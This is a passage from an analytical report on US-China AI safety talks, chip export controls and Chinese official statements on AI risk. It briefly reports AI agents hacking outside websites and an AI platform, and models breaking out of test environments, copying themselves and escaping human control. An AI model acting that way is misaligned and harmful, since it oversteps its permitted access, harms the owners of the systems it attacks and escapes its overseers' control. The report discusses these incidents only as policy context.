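The second condition makes the objection to American restrictions part of an argument for cooperation. Cai did not ask Washington to lift the chip controls before discussing loss of control, but she wanted to prevent safety from becoming a new reason for controls, including on cloud services, which BIS restricted six months later.

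Other Chinese experts focused less on restrictions. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University called a sweeping agreement unrealistic and proposed exchanges on safety testing, joint exercises and ways to communicate about incidents. She worried that a government might mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. Her colleague Sun Chenghao wanted to extend the nuclear statement to Britain, France and Russia and add practical rules to it, because he thought a total ban on AI in nuclear command was unrealistic.

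The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank close to the security authorities, warned in an essay on 13 May that loss of control over AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises. When a centre at the think tank wrote about AI safety in December 2024, it did not explicitly discuss loss of control. These experts don't speak for the state, but their proposals show that Chinese discussion of the talks covered much more than chips.

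### AI joins the trade talks

Bessent expected the dialogue to begin four to eight weeks after the summit, but it took about four months. On 21 July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) cited a Reuters report that the two sides were planning to meet before Xi's visit to Washington.

According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators said that Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the AI race, particularly after China launched its new AI organisation with 28 other countries in July. Gewirtz also describes Washington as seeking the talks, but gives a different reason. The Chinese commentators also predicted that Washington would tighten its controls further, but the Chinese government still went ahead with the meeting that summer.

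Vice Premier He Lifeng, who leads China's trade negotiations, met Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, for economic talks in New York on 20 September. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) has one short sentence on AI, after the trade business: the teams "also held dialogues on AI-related issues". China's Commerce Ministry later described this as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

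The officials who now discuss AI risk also negotiate tariffs and trade restrictions, whereas in Geneva a diplomat led the Chinese side. This makes it easier for either side to link safety to chips, and harder for outsiders to tell whether they have. The change may simply reflect which channel between the two governments was working best.

A few days later, Xi urged AI safeguards at the White House while Trump resisted curbs, according to the headline of The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). Under Biden, by Gewirtz's account, the Americans had been the ones pressing a reluctant China to talk about AI safety.

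Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the two leaders agreed on a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and on a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and gives its deadline as "by November", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump prefers the term "super intelligence", or SI, to "artificial intelligence", so the name does not mean that the talks are limited to AI that is smarter than people.

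An example shows the purpose of the channel. OpenAI had admitted that its agents hacked into outside websites, including an Australian government data portal. If such an agent entered a sensitive Chinese network, Chinese officials would see an intrusion from an American company's machines and would have to guess whether somebody had ordered it. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who wrote that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no attack was under way. A warning from Washington could help, provided that both sides had agreed on what counts as an incident and who answers the call, which Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in the same article, says are the real questions.

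Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, also wrote in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will China and the US discuss in November's AI dialogue?") that time had been very short in September. People connected with the Chinese negotiators told the account that the two governments planned to discuss specific problems in November, and the account described three possible directions.

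The first was a common way to classify and grade AI risks, including agreed definitions of "major risk" and severe loss of control. The second was rules for reporting incidents in which a model escapes or people lose control of it, covering what to report, how fast, what information to share, and what happens if a side fails to report. The third was broader participation, with China fully involved and more countries heard.

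None of the three directions concerns chips, which counts against the idea that Beijing now values the dialogue mainly as a place to complain about the controls. However, the directions come from a media account that may not reflect China's full negotiating position, and He Lifeng could raise chips in the same talks under another agenda item. The proposal on reporting is also more demanding than anything China has offered other countries, because it includes consequences for failing to report.

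### Shenzhen, and the round promised for November

Bessent described the American aims in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations on 10 November. He expected the two sides to share good practice for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in charge. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) also reports that he described the incident channel, through which either side could promptly warn the other.

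Three days later in Beijing, Wang Yi told an American delegation that the two countries should widen their cooperation, including on AI. Minh Phương (2026) adds in the Vietnamese news report *Trung Quốc* that, in the same meeting, Wang objected to politicising the relationship and to stretching the concept of security too far.

On 16 November, days before Trump was due in China, BIS restricted Chinese companies' remote use of American chips. If the controls still caused Beijing to refuse talks, a refusal would have been expected then. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected to the rule, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). But Xi still met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November and told him that the two countries should "strengthen communication and coordination" to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI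 under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

Xinhua's report does not mention chips. In a separate passage on trade, Xi asked both sides to "address each other's concerns", which could include chips. The ministries seem to have made the complaint while Xi kept to the common interest, but an official summary of an hour-long meeting leaves out much of what was said.

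The Americans announced more than the Chinese did. On 20 November Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him describing two rather different rules: that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and that "no major military operation" should start without a person. Only the first would clearly cover a drone choosing a target.

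Xinhua's report includes neither the guardrails nor the military rule. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the military understanding was not in any written statement released after the meeting. Until Beijing confirms it, the understanding is an American official's account of what Xi agreed to, and it carries less weight than the 2024 nuclear statement.

The promised November round was a separate meeting, and there is no confirmation that it took place. *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Gilad Abiri, 2026), an opinion article for the Chinese news outlet Caixin, appeared on 24 November with a caption that still described the round as scheduled for that month. The Taiwanese outlet United Daily News reported that the two sides had settled on 27 November and were preparing the round within the trade mechanism. No other report has confirmed that date.

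### Chips for safety

"Chips for safety" is a proposed exchange in which the United States would loosen its export controls on advanced AI chips and China would commit to stronger AI safety measures. For example, Washington might license a more powerful chip once China required independent tests of its most capable models. The idea appeals to people who think each government has something the other wants.

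Each government would risk the other not keeping its side of the bargain. Washington can count the chips it licenses, but it would struggle to check how thoroughly a Chinese laboratory had tested a model, and it couldn't take the chips back if the testing lapsed. Washington has also changed its rules many times, so it could stop further sales after China had passed its law.

Neither government is publicly known to have proposed such a deal. Singer, who opposes it, writes that it was rejected in 2024, but he doesn't say who proposed or rejected it. He also writes that China wanted the controls lifted at Geneva, but that is only half of the exchange. The published results of the 2026 summits don't include such a deal. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times, considers any "grand bargain" on AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

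When the United States loosened the controls, its terms for H200 sales covered payment, volume and the testing of shipments, but included no promise about the safety of Chinese models. KJZZ reports that by November 2026 Trump was saying he wanted China to have only "older chips" and would accept selling it none.

Offering chips may also win fewer concessions from Beijing than it would have in 2024. Gewirtz says that Chinese regulators have stopped AI companies from buying Nvidia chips they want, for fear of dependence on the United States. Bessent likewise spoke of a "paucity of orders" for the H200. Nvidia's licensed sales to China in 2026 show that Chinese companies did want the chips, but a government that discourages its companies from buying them is unlikely to concede much for permission to buy more.

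### Which effect does the evidence support?

Some evidence, mostly Gewirtz's recollection, suggests that the controls made Beijing slower to talk. Gewirtz recalls that they were one grievance among several and that the reluctance ended while the US was tightening them. The controls do not explain most of the long gap that followed. The clearest evidence against a lasting refusal is the meeting in Shenzhen, where Xi asked for more coordination on AI three days after a new restriction.

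The evidence that Chinese officials used the talks to complain is stronger, at least for 2024, because the Chinese Foreign Ministry itself reported the complaint. In 2026 the objections continued, but the public ones came mostly from ministries and Wang Yi, alongside offers to cooperate. How much time He Lifeng spent discussing chips in New York is unknown.

Most of what the public knows about the closed meetings comes from Americans, who have their own interests in how the talks are described. Gewirtz served in the administration that imposed the controls and also wanted the talks. His admission that the controls hindered the talks is believable partly because it doesn't make that policy look good. His explanation of how Beijing came to accept the talks suits the administration better, since it implies that Washington could have both the talks and the controls. Singer gives no source for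 his claim about China's motive at Geneva, and Bessent was presenting the results of his own president's trip. A Chinese negotiator might attribute Beijing's initial reluctance to some other American step, or might disagree that Beijing was reluctant.

The claim with the least support is that the controls made Chinese officials quieter about AI safety at home. Two months after the delegation complained in Geneva, the Central Committee called for an oversight system for AI safety. The emergency plan that listed AI safety as a risk to monitor came six weeks after the AI Diffusion Rule, while the two governments were not discussing AI risk. Sheehan asked people involved in TC260's 2025 framework what its new passages on misuse and loss of control meant. They told him that these issues were on the agenda but that they did not yet know what they thought about them. They seem to have been undecided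 about the danger rather than keeping quiet because of the chip controls. Officials might have said even more without the controls, but the record of the talks is not enough to tell.

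## Do the changes follow the chip controls or something else?

If the chip controls drove what Chinese officials said about AI risk, their statements should cluster in the weeks after Washington tightened them. The table below lists sixteen times a Party or state body, or TC260, described AI as a source of danger. It leaves out joint texts such as the Bletchley Declaration, remarks in meetings with American officials, answers to reporters, and binding rules for companies.

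| Date | US chip controls | Chinese statement on AI risk | Days since last tightening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | First controls (tighter) | | |
| 28 April 2023 | | Politburo meeting on the economy | 203 |
| 17 October 2023 | Wider chip rule released (tighter) | | |
| 18 October 2023 | | Global AI Governance Initiative | 1 |
| 4 July 2024 | | Shanghai Declaration, at WAIC | 261 |
| 18 July 2024 | | Third Plenum decision | 275 |
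| 9 September 2024 | | TC260 framework 1.0 | 328 |
| 2 December 2024 | Chipmaking equipment, related software and high-bandwidth memory (tighter) | | |
| 13 January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule (tighter) | | |
| 21 January 2025 | | Ding Xuexiang at Davos | 8 |
| 25 February 2025 | | National Emergency Response Plan | 43 |
| 28 February 2025 | | Politburo session on a safer China | 46 |
| 15 April 2025 | H20 licence requirement becomes public (tighter) | | |
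| 25 April 2025 | | Politburo session on AI | 10 |
| May 2025 | Diffusion Rule dropped (looser) | | |
| July 2025 | H20 sales allowed again (looser) | | |
| 26 July 2025 | | Global AI Governance Action Plan, at WAIC | 102 |
| 15 September 2025 | | TC260 framework 2.0 | 153 |
| 29 September 2025 | Affiliates Rule (tighter) | | |
| 23 October 2025 | | Five-Year Plan recommendations | 24 |
| 10 November 2025 | Affiliates Rule suspended (looser) | | |
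| 8 December 2025 | H200 sales announced (looser) | | |
| 13 January 2026 | H200 rule issued (looser) | | |
| 30 January 2026 | | Xi on future industries | 123 |
| 31 May 2026 | Guidance on Chinese units abroad (tighter in effect) | | |
| 17 July 2026 | | Xi's speech at WAIC | 47 |
| 13 September 2026 | | Chen Yixin's essay | 105 |
| 14 September 2026 | | TC260 framework 3.0 | 106 |

The two H200 dates come from a Bureau of Industry and Security press release, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), issued two days before the rule became law. The Chinese trade-law scholar Cui, in *Facts and Analysis of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls*, dates the Affiliates Rule to 29 September 2025.

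Seven of the sixteen statements came within 60 days of a tightening, but several of the most important ones did not. The Third Plenum clause and TC260's first framework came nine to eleven months after the most recent new restriction. Xi first spoke of technology getting out of control seventeen days after Washington loosened its rules on the H200. His Shanghai speech did follow a tightening, but only a minor one, since the May 2026 guidance confirmed that a 2023 rule still applied.

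### One day apart in October 2023

The closest match in timing in the table is between the wider US chip rule of 17 October 2023 and China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 18 October. Beijing is twelve hours ahead of Washington in October, so the gap was less than a day. The Initiative also objects to "technological monopolies", so it could be read as a reply.

An official who heard about the new chip rule on the evening of 17 October might have had time to revise a sentence of the Initiative, but not to write the document. It was a statement of principles for the whole world, and Xi presented it at a summit that China had been planning for months. Its line on human control was already two years old. Beijing did announce a ban on mineral exports in December 2024, one day after a round of American controls, but a ministry can prepare a ban in advance and wait for an occasion to use it,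 and that ban named the United States as its target.

The Bletchley summit was also two weeks away, and if China expected to be asked to sign a text written by others, it had good reason to publish its own first. There is no direct evidence that this was the motive, but it explains the timing at least as well as the chip rule does.

The new rule almost certainly did not determine when the Initiative appeared, but the older controls probably influenced what China wrote about access to technology.

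### What chance alone would produce

Some matches would occur even if Chinese officials paid no attention to Washington. The calculation below illustrates how many to expect, but it cannot establish a cause.

The period from 8 October 2022 to 15 November 2026, the day before the newest restriction, lasted 1,500 days. The table has seven tightenings, so the 60 days after each one add up to 420 days. The windows after the rules of 2 December 2024 and 13 January 2025 overlap by 18 days, which should count only once. That leaves 402 days, so the share of the period inside a window is:

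p = 402 / 1,500 = 0.268

Seven of the sixteen statements in the table fall inside the windows. If all sixteen had fallen on random days, each would have had a 26.8% chance of landing inside a window, so about 4.3 would be expected there by chance. Seven or more would have landed inside about 11% of the time.

Some of these statements would have come out at about the same time whatever the US did, because WAIC meets every July, TC260 publishes its framework every September and the Davos forum takes place every January. The table below shows the calculation without the seven statements tied to those events, and then with the two February 2025 texts also counted as one, because they came three days apart and echoed the same plenum decision. The last row also leaves out the Belt and Road Forum, the two plenums and the Politburo's April meeting on the economy, all of which follow their own schedules.

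| Statements counted | Number (m) | Expected by chance | Found | Chance of at least that many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16 | 4.3 | 7 | 11% |
| Without WAIC, TC260 and Davos | 9 | 2.4 | 5 | 6% |
| Also merging the texts of February 2025 | 8 | 2.1 | 4 | 14% |
| Also without other scheduled meetings | 4 | 1.1 | 2 | 29% |

The match looks stronger without the yearly events, because Washington rarely tightened the controls in summer and most of the WAIC and TC260 texts fell outside the windows. Two reasonable changes to the list weaken the match again.

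Even these percentages make the match look stronger than it is, because they are calculated as if each statement were independent of the others. Four of the seven matches fall between 21 January and 25 April 2025. The US had tightened the controls so often around then that the windows cover 162 of the 194 days from 3 December 2024 to 14 June 2025. Anything that made Chinese officials talk about AI that winter would have produced matches. For example, DeepSeek released R1 the day before Ding's speech, and officials were still carrying out the plenum decision.

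The result also depends on which American measures are counted. A timeline in Malay Mail (2025) includes the blacklisting of 36 Chinese companies in December 2022. Caixin Global's *Major U.S.-led Efforts to Limit China’s Chip and AI Ambitions* (2025) also lists Japan and the Netherlands joining the restrictions in January 2023. Counting both as tightenings would raise the number of matches expected by chance above five but add no actual matches.

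A real effect could also go undetected with so few events. If every tightening doubled the rate at which Chinese bodies issued statements for the next 60 days, about 6.8 of the sixteen statements would be expected to fall inside those windows, which is almost exactly what happened. If the tightenings had no effect, seven or more would still fall inside them about one time in nine. Telling these two possibilities apart with reasonable confidence would take roughly fifty independent statements, more than China has issued.

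### The role of ChatGPT

The dates cannot show whether the chip controls caused the change in 2023, because ChatGPT came out weeks after the first controls. But ChatGPT also affected countries that faced no controls. The American and British governments started talking much more about extreme AI risk that same year, and both announced safety institutes in November. A cause common to all three countries explains the change in China better than one that applied only to China.

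The timing of discussion within China fits this explanation. Sheehan describes technical and policy debate building quickly in the first half of 2023. That June, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed laboratory, held a full day of talks on frontier AI safety between leading Chinese and Western scientists.

The release of ChatGPT explains the later years less convincingly. In April 2023 the Politburo said only a few words about "risks", and the chatbot rules of that summer were mostly about political content. Official texts did not describe models that copy themselves or help people build weapons until 2024, and they became more exact after that. One product launch cannot explain four years of increasingly specific language, but the general progress of AI might. For instance, according to an August 2026 headline in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, its indices of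 frontier risk had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold.

### Did the scientists persuade the leadership?

Senior scientists are the most likely source of the technical detail. Andrew Yao had mentioned AI safety in talks since about 2020, and did so more often and more urgently in 2023. That October, he and Xue Lan wrote a paper with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known AI researchers in the West, warning of mass deaths and even human extinction. They asked large technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. In the same month, Xi adopted the phrase on human control that Xue's committee had written in 2021.

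In March 2024, Yao and other Chinese scientists met foreign colleagues in Beijing and recommended red lines that AI developers should not cross. The head of Zhipu also signed the recommendations. The Third Plenum clause came four months later. Sheehan argues that this order matters because scientists have more influence over policy in China than in the United States, where company executives often dominate the debate. Chinese academics sit on the government's advisory bodies, and officials consult them when drafting policy.

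But some of these scientists had been giving warnings for years before the leadership took up the subject. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* traces the views of Huang Tiejun, who later led the Beijing academy, back to a 2015 article about machines that might surpass the human brain. Huang was mostly hopeful then, but wrote that people might meet either "angels or devils". Gao Wen's paper on catastrophic AI appeared in 2021. Persuasion by scientists alone does not easily explain why the leadership responded in 2023 and 2024 but not earlier. One possible explanation is that ChatGPT made the scientists' warnings easier to believe.

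The scientists also disagreed with one another, so officials who listened to all of them would not have heard a single message. At WAIC in 2024, Gao called human-level AI a distant possibility, while Yao and Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, argued that research should urgently shift towards safety. In 2022, before ChatGPT, Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University had said that people had already lost control of AI while it was still rudimentary. He meant that neural networks behave unpredictably, though, and he dismissed the risk that people would use AI to create weapons.

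The scientists may also have motives other than concern about safety. Logogram points out that Zhang is chief scientist of a company that sells AI security products, and suggests that some experts may talk about safety to appear farsighted. Huang signed a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. He later said that it was better to build stronger shields than to blunt the spear, yet his academy has not produced much safety research. But most of the remarks Logogram collected were made in Chinese to Chinese audiences, so the scientists were probably not trying to reassure foreigners.

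Officials can also influence scientists. Logogram notes that Chinese experts avoid contradicting Party guidelines but have considerable freedom while the leadership is undecided. Some of the increase in public warnings after October 2023 could therefore have happened because Xi had shown that the subject was acceptable.

### Closer to the frontier, and alarmed by it

In DigiChina's forum, Xiaomeng Lu attributes the new emphasis on safety to the progress of Chinese models. She writes that while those models lagged, decision makers treated the safety of general-purpose models as a distant concern and thought it was enough to regulate how people used AI.

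Her explanation fits 2026 well. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third, behind two Anthropic models, on the Vals Index, which compares AI models. According to RANE, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was almost as good as Anthropic's Mythos at finding software flaws. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, interprets that summer's talks on limiting model exports as a sign of growing concern about Chinese models' cyber capabilities.

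Lu's explanation fits 2024 less well. The plenum clause and TC260's first framework, with its entries on weapons and self-copying AI, both came out before DeepSeek's R1, when Chinese officials had little reason to think their models were close to the frontier. Some people in the industry doubt that the gap has closed even now. Jamestown Foundation reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had 5% of America's computing power and was therefore two years behind. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster 2026) gives the usual Silicon Valley estimate of the gap as about six months, and cites an analysis by the American and British governments that rated the best Chinese models well behind American ones at offensive hacking.

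If Chinese models were still behind, American ones may have caused the alarm. Chinese experts have told Webster that if AI starts to behave in unexpected and dangerous ways, the Americans will probably see it first. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab similarly told Mint that people in American laboratories "may see more dangerous things". Officials in a country close behind can watch what goes wrong elsewhere and may expect to have time to react.

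American incidents influenced the texts of September 2026. Chen named American models in his essay, and TC260 described models that broke out of test environments and attacked real systems. But Xi had used the phrase "technology out of control" in January, before Anthropic released Mythos. His Shanghai speech on 17 July also came before it was known that OpenAI's agents were behind an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. These events can therefore explain the detail in the later texts but not the leadership's first use of the phrase.

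If American models alarmed Chinese officials, they would still be reacting to the United States, but to its AI laboratories rather than its export rules. Mythos would have worried them just as much if the US had lifted every chip control in 2025.

### An audience abroad

China's wish for influence abroad explains where its officials spoke and how senior they were. Shanghai's leaders already had international ambitions for WAIC when they introduced it in 2018, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* (2026). Concordia AI notes that no official as senior as the premier attended before 2024. Premier Li Qiang attended in 2024 and 2025, and Xi attended in 2026.

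China's interest in global AI rules also predates the chip controls. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American research institute that warns AI could cause human extinction, says China has signalled since at least 2017 that it is willing to engage. MIRI wants international agreements on AI and collected statements that support its case, so the memo is better evidence that such statements exist than that they are typical.

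A desire for influence abroad does not easily explain texts that few foreigners would read. The emergency plan gave instructions to Chinese officials, and Xi spoke of technology getting out of control at a closed Politburo session months before he addressed the conference. Sinica Podcast's *Samm Sacks and Paul Triolo on WAIC 2026, Xi's AI Speech* (2026) gives domestic reasons for Xi's appearance as much weight as geopolitical ones.

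The change may also be smaller than the speeches suggest. Asia Society's report on WAIC 2026 includes different impressions from two people who went to Shanghai. Paul Triolo saw a "major evolution" in thinking, and quotes a leading safety researcher who joked that Xi's remarks "could have been written by me". Alvin Wang Graylin's contacts close to the regulators told him that "safety" still meant security and control of information, and he found that Chinese laboratories mostly treated it as a compliance matter. Both may be right, since Triolo was describing the speech and the safety institutes, while Graylin was describing regulators and companies. If so, the language has changed more than the institutions have, as we would expect if it were meant in large part for foreign audiences.

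| Explanation | Explains best | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|
| Chip controls | Complaints about access and supply chains | Several of the most important safety texts came long after a tightening, or after a loosening |
| ChatGPT | The start of wider discussion in 2023 | Language became more specific years later |
| Chinese scientists | Technical detail, and phrases that leaders later adopted | They warned for years with little effect, and disagreed |
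| Chinese models nearing the frontier | The greater prominence of safety in 2026 | The plenum clause and TC260's first framework came too early |
| American models and incidents | Details in the texts of September 2026 | Xi raised technology out of control before them |
| Influence abroad | WAIC texts and the rank of the speakers | Instructions and closed sessions for Chinese officials |

These explanations work better together than separately. Scientists supplied the ideas, ChatGPT and later models made them seem urgent, and leaders repeated them to gain influence. The chip controls explain the warnings poorly, though they are the best explanation for the complaints that appear beside them.

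### From scarce chips to open models

The controls may also have affected Chinese thinking about safety by changing what Chinese companies built. A company short of chips has reason to make models that need less computing, and to publish their weights so that other people can run them on their own machines. If the published models become powerful enough to be dangerous, the shortage will have helped create a safety problem for the government.

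Several facts support the first part of this argument. Jin and colleagues point out that DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on the H800, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with earlier American restrictions. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* finds that many Chinese developers of open-weight models prioritize computational efficiency. The shortage also affects how companies serve customers. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after presenting Kimi K3 because demand had overwhelmed its computers. Open weights allow outside companies to serve some of the users that Moonshot cannot.

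Jin and colleagues' comparison of programmers is weaker evidence than it appears. They could not see where programmers lived, so they sorted activity on the code-sharing site GitHub by time of day. They counted activity in 18 of the 24 hours as Chinese and the rest as American, so a programmer in Berlin or Bangalore would probably have counted as Chinese for much of the working day. They also compared activity with the week before each American measure. For the rule of 7 October 2022, that week was almost entirely China's National Day holiday, so activity would have risen afterwards anyway. A further comparison with projects unrelated to language models should remove some of the holiday effect, but the headline figures do not include it.

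Their evidence on research has a similar problem. They found that Chinese scientists published relatively more on efficient AI after the first controls, but they compared numbers of papers, not shares. Chinese AI research was growing quickly in general, so some of the increase would have appeared even if scientists' interests had stayed the same.

Openness also had causes unrelated to chips. Webster traces Xi's phrase "open source and openness" to the 2017 AI plan, and Jin and colleagues acknowledge that China supported open-source AI before the controls. Meta faced no export controls and still published its Llama models. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026), from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, proposes five explanations that may all apply at once. It estimates that training a leading open model costs around 200 million, which companies cannot recover by selling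 the model itself.

Chinese companies also give commercial reasons for openness. Li Zixuan, a manager at Zhipu, told an interviewer that DeepSeek's fame had changed his company's view of openness, and that American customers would not trust a closed Chinese service. Chip shortages may still influence which companies choose openness. ByteDance keeps its main models closed, and Alibaba has at times kept some of its best models closed. Webster explains that Alibaba has more infrastructure for serving users than start-ups have, and wants to sell those users other cloud services.

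The second part of the argument, that open models led to official concern, has stronger support. TC260 warned about criminal misuse of open weights in 2025 and about removable safeguards in 2026. In May 2026, an intellectual property court of China's Supreme People's Court held a discussion on the subject. According to the Jamestown Foundation, one participant, Gu Lingyun, worried that nobody can recall an open model or track its copies. Another, Chen Bing of Nankai University, proposed three levels of control. Developers would register ordinary open models with regulators. More advanced models would need a security assessment and face export controls. Developers generally could not publish the technology most important to national security.

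Another legal scholar, Huang Li, wants a list of models that companies may not publish, including any whose weights could help someone make biological or chemical weapons. These are scholars' proposals, but officials have also met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on the most advanced models.

Open weights have security advantages too, at least in the broad Chinese sense of *anquan*. A ministry or army unit that has a model's weights can run it offline on secret data, and no foreign company can switch it off. The chip controls have made that independence more valuable, so they may have given Beijing a reason to keep open models as well as a new reason to worry about them.

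Several Chinese developers told Graylin that the controls harm safety more directly, because a company short of computing power is more likely to skimp on testing. The claim is plausible, since testing uses computing power, but people who want more chips have an interest in making it. More chips would also let the same companies train more powerful models, and they might not spend the extra capacity on testing.

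If the chip controls changed official language by changing the kinds of models companies build, the effect would take years to appear. TC260's first detailed warning about open weights came almost three years after the first chip rule, so a test limited to the 60 days after a rule would miss it.

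## What does the record show about how China responds to US pressure?

An analyst cannot tell from the dates of official statements alone whether pressure on China works or backfires. Robert Jervis's spiral and deterrence models help because they also yield predictions about conduct. The analyst can check these against what Chinese officials say at home about AI safety, whether they will discuss it with Washington, and how hard China pushes to make its own chips.

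### Jervis's two models

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis 1978) describes the *security dilemma*, in which many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could threaten Germany's trade and colonies whether or not Britain meant it to.

Jervis compared the problem to a stag hunt. The hunters catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter would rather have the stag, but each may chase a rabbit for fear that someone else will. For two AI powers, the stag would be careful development by both, and the rabbit would be racing ahead alone. Jervis thought states are more likely to cooperate when being cheated would hurt them less, when they would gain less by cheating, or when they have more reason to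 expect the other side to cooperate.

Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, traces the spiral and deterrence models to different mistakes about a rival. In the spiral model, two states could settle their differences, but each exaggerates the other's hostility, and each side's threats confirm the other's fears. In the deterrence model, an aggressive state underestimates how firmly others will resist it, especially if they have offered compromises.

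Jervis argued that people who quarrel over the two models mostly disagree about the rival's intentions, not about theory. Two American officials could accept both models and still recommend opposite policies if one thinks China fears being cut off and the other thinks it wants to dominate.

A teaching note, MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, adds that threats and rewards may both work or both fail. It lists conditions that make concessions dangerous, including when the thing conceded would strengthen the rival. Chips meet this condition because China could use them to train more powerful models. But according to the note, firmness is riskier against a state that believes its demands are legitimate, and the Chinese government presents buying chips as ordinary trade. The conditions therefore don't settle which model fits China.

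### What the models predict about the chip controls

| Evidence | Spiral model | Deterrence model | Little response to either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety language at home | Falls after a tightening, recovers after a loosening | Rises under pressure, fades after a loosening | Follows AI progress and advice from Chinese experts |
| Talks with Washington | Break off after a tightening, resume after a loosening | Begin under pressure, lose their purpose after a loosening | Depend on new AI models, American interest and other events |
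| Drive for Chinese chips | Speeds up after a tightening, slows after a loosening | Slows under pressure, speeds up after a loosening | Continues roughly as planned |

The deterrence column applies only if a rival can avoid a penalty by changing its conduct. The chip controls don't meet this condition, because the United States did not tie them to AI safety and Chinese officials could not have ended them by testing models more carefully. If US pressure still led Chinese officials to talk more about safety, they were probably seeking goodwill or trying to head off the next restriction.

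### Safety language

Neither the spiral model nor the deterrence model explains this evidence well. Until January 2025, every major US step tightened restrictions, yet Chinese texts on AI safety became more frequent and more specific, which contradicts a simple spiral. This trend continued as the US loosened restrictions in 2025 and early 2026, when the deterrence model would predict less Chinese interest. In the comparison of dates, the texts also did not clearly cluster after the US tightened restrictions.

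The complaints that accompany the warnings fit the spiral model better. TC260 has listed foreign export restrictions among AI's risks since 2024, and Chen Yixin did the same in 2026. Part of the Chinese state therefore describes the controls as a threat, although American officials had justified them as a defence against Chinese weapons.

Jervis describes this kind of mismatch. Leaders who think their aims are peaceful tend to assume others can see that. When American troops advanced towards China's border during the Korean War, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said China would not intervene because it understood the United States was no threat. China intervened, and American leaders took the intervention as proof of Chinese hostility.

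But an ambitious China would also object to the controls, since they hinder its ambitions. The complaints show that Beijing dislikes the controls, which all three accounts predict.

### Willingness to talk

Beijing's early coolness towards Biden's proposals fits the spiral model, but its agreement to talks in November 2023, when Washington was tightening restrictions, does not. The deterrence model can explain that agreement, but it does not easily explain why China agreed to a new dialogue in May 2026, after months in which Washington had mostly been loosening restrictions.

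The third account explains May 2026 more easily, because Anthropic's Mythos had just appeared. In DigiChina's forum *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society writes that Chinese officials at first suspected the model was American hype or a pretext for denying China access, but then began to worry that American companies would keep such tools to themselves while Chinese telecom networks and infrastructure stayed exposed. That worry gives China a reason to talk to the US whatever happens to chip sales.

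Events around the Shenzhen summit fit all three accounts. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures after the American chip rule of 16 November 2026, yet Xi gave Trump a rare airport welcome two days later and then pledged more cooperation on AI. A supporter of deterrence could say that pressure had made Xi conciliatory, while a supporter of the spiral model could answer that he feared further controls and was trying to stop the exchange. The rule may also have changed little, since China was hosting a regional summit that week and the leaders had already agreed to discuss AI.

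Alicia García Herrero, an economist quoted by NDTV, thinks Beijing blamed the new rule on divisions within the American government and saw Trump as its best hope of preventing more. Her explanation doesn't belong to either model. Simple versions of both treat each country as a single actor, but a government that sees friends and opponents on the other side can threaten one group and embrace the other in the same week.

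### The drive for Chinese chips

This evidence supports the spiral model's prediction that US pressure makes China seek self-reliance, but not its prediction that easing the pressure weakens that effort. In April 2025, the month Washington began requiring licences for the H20, Xi told the Politburo to concentrate on advanced chips and an AI system that does not depend on foreign suppliers. If fear of American restrictions were the only reason, permission to buy the more powerful H200 should have weakened the effort.

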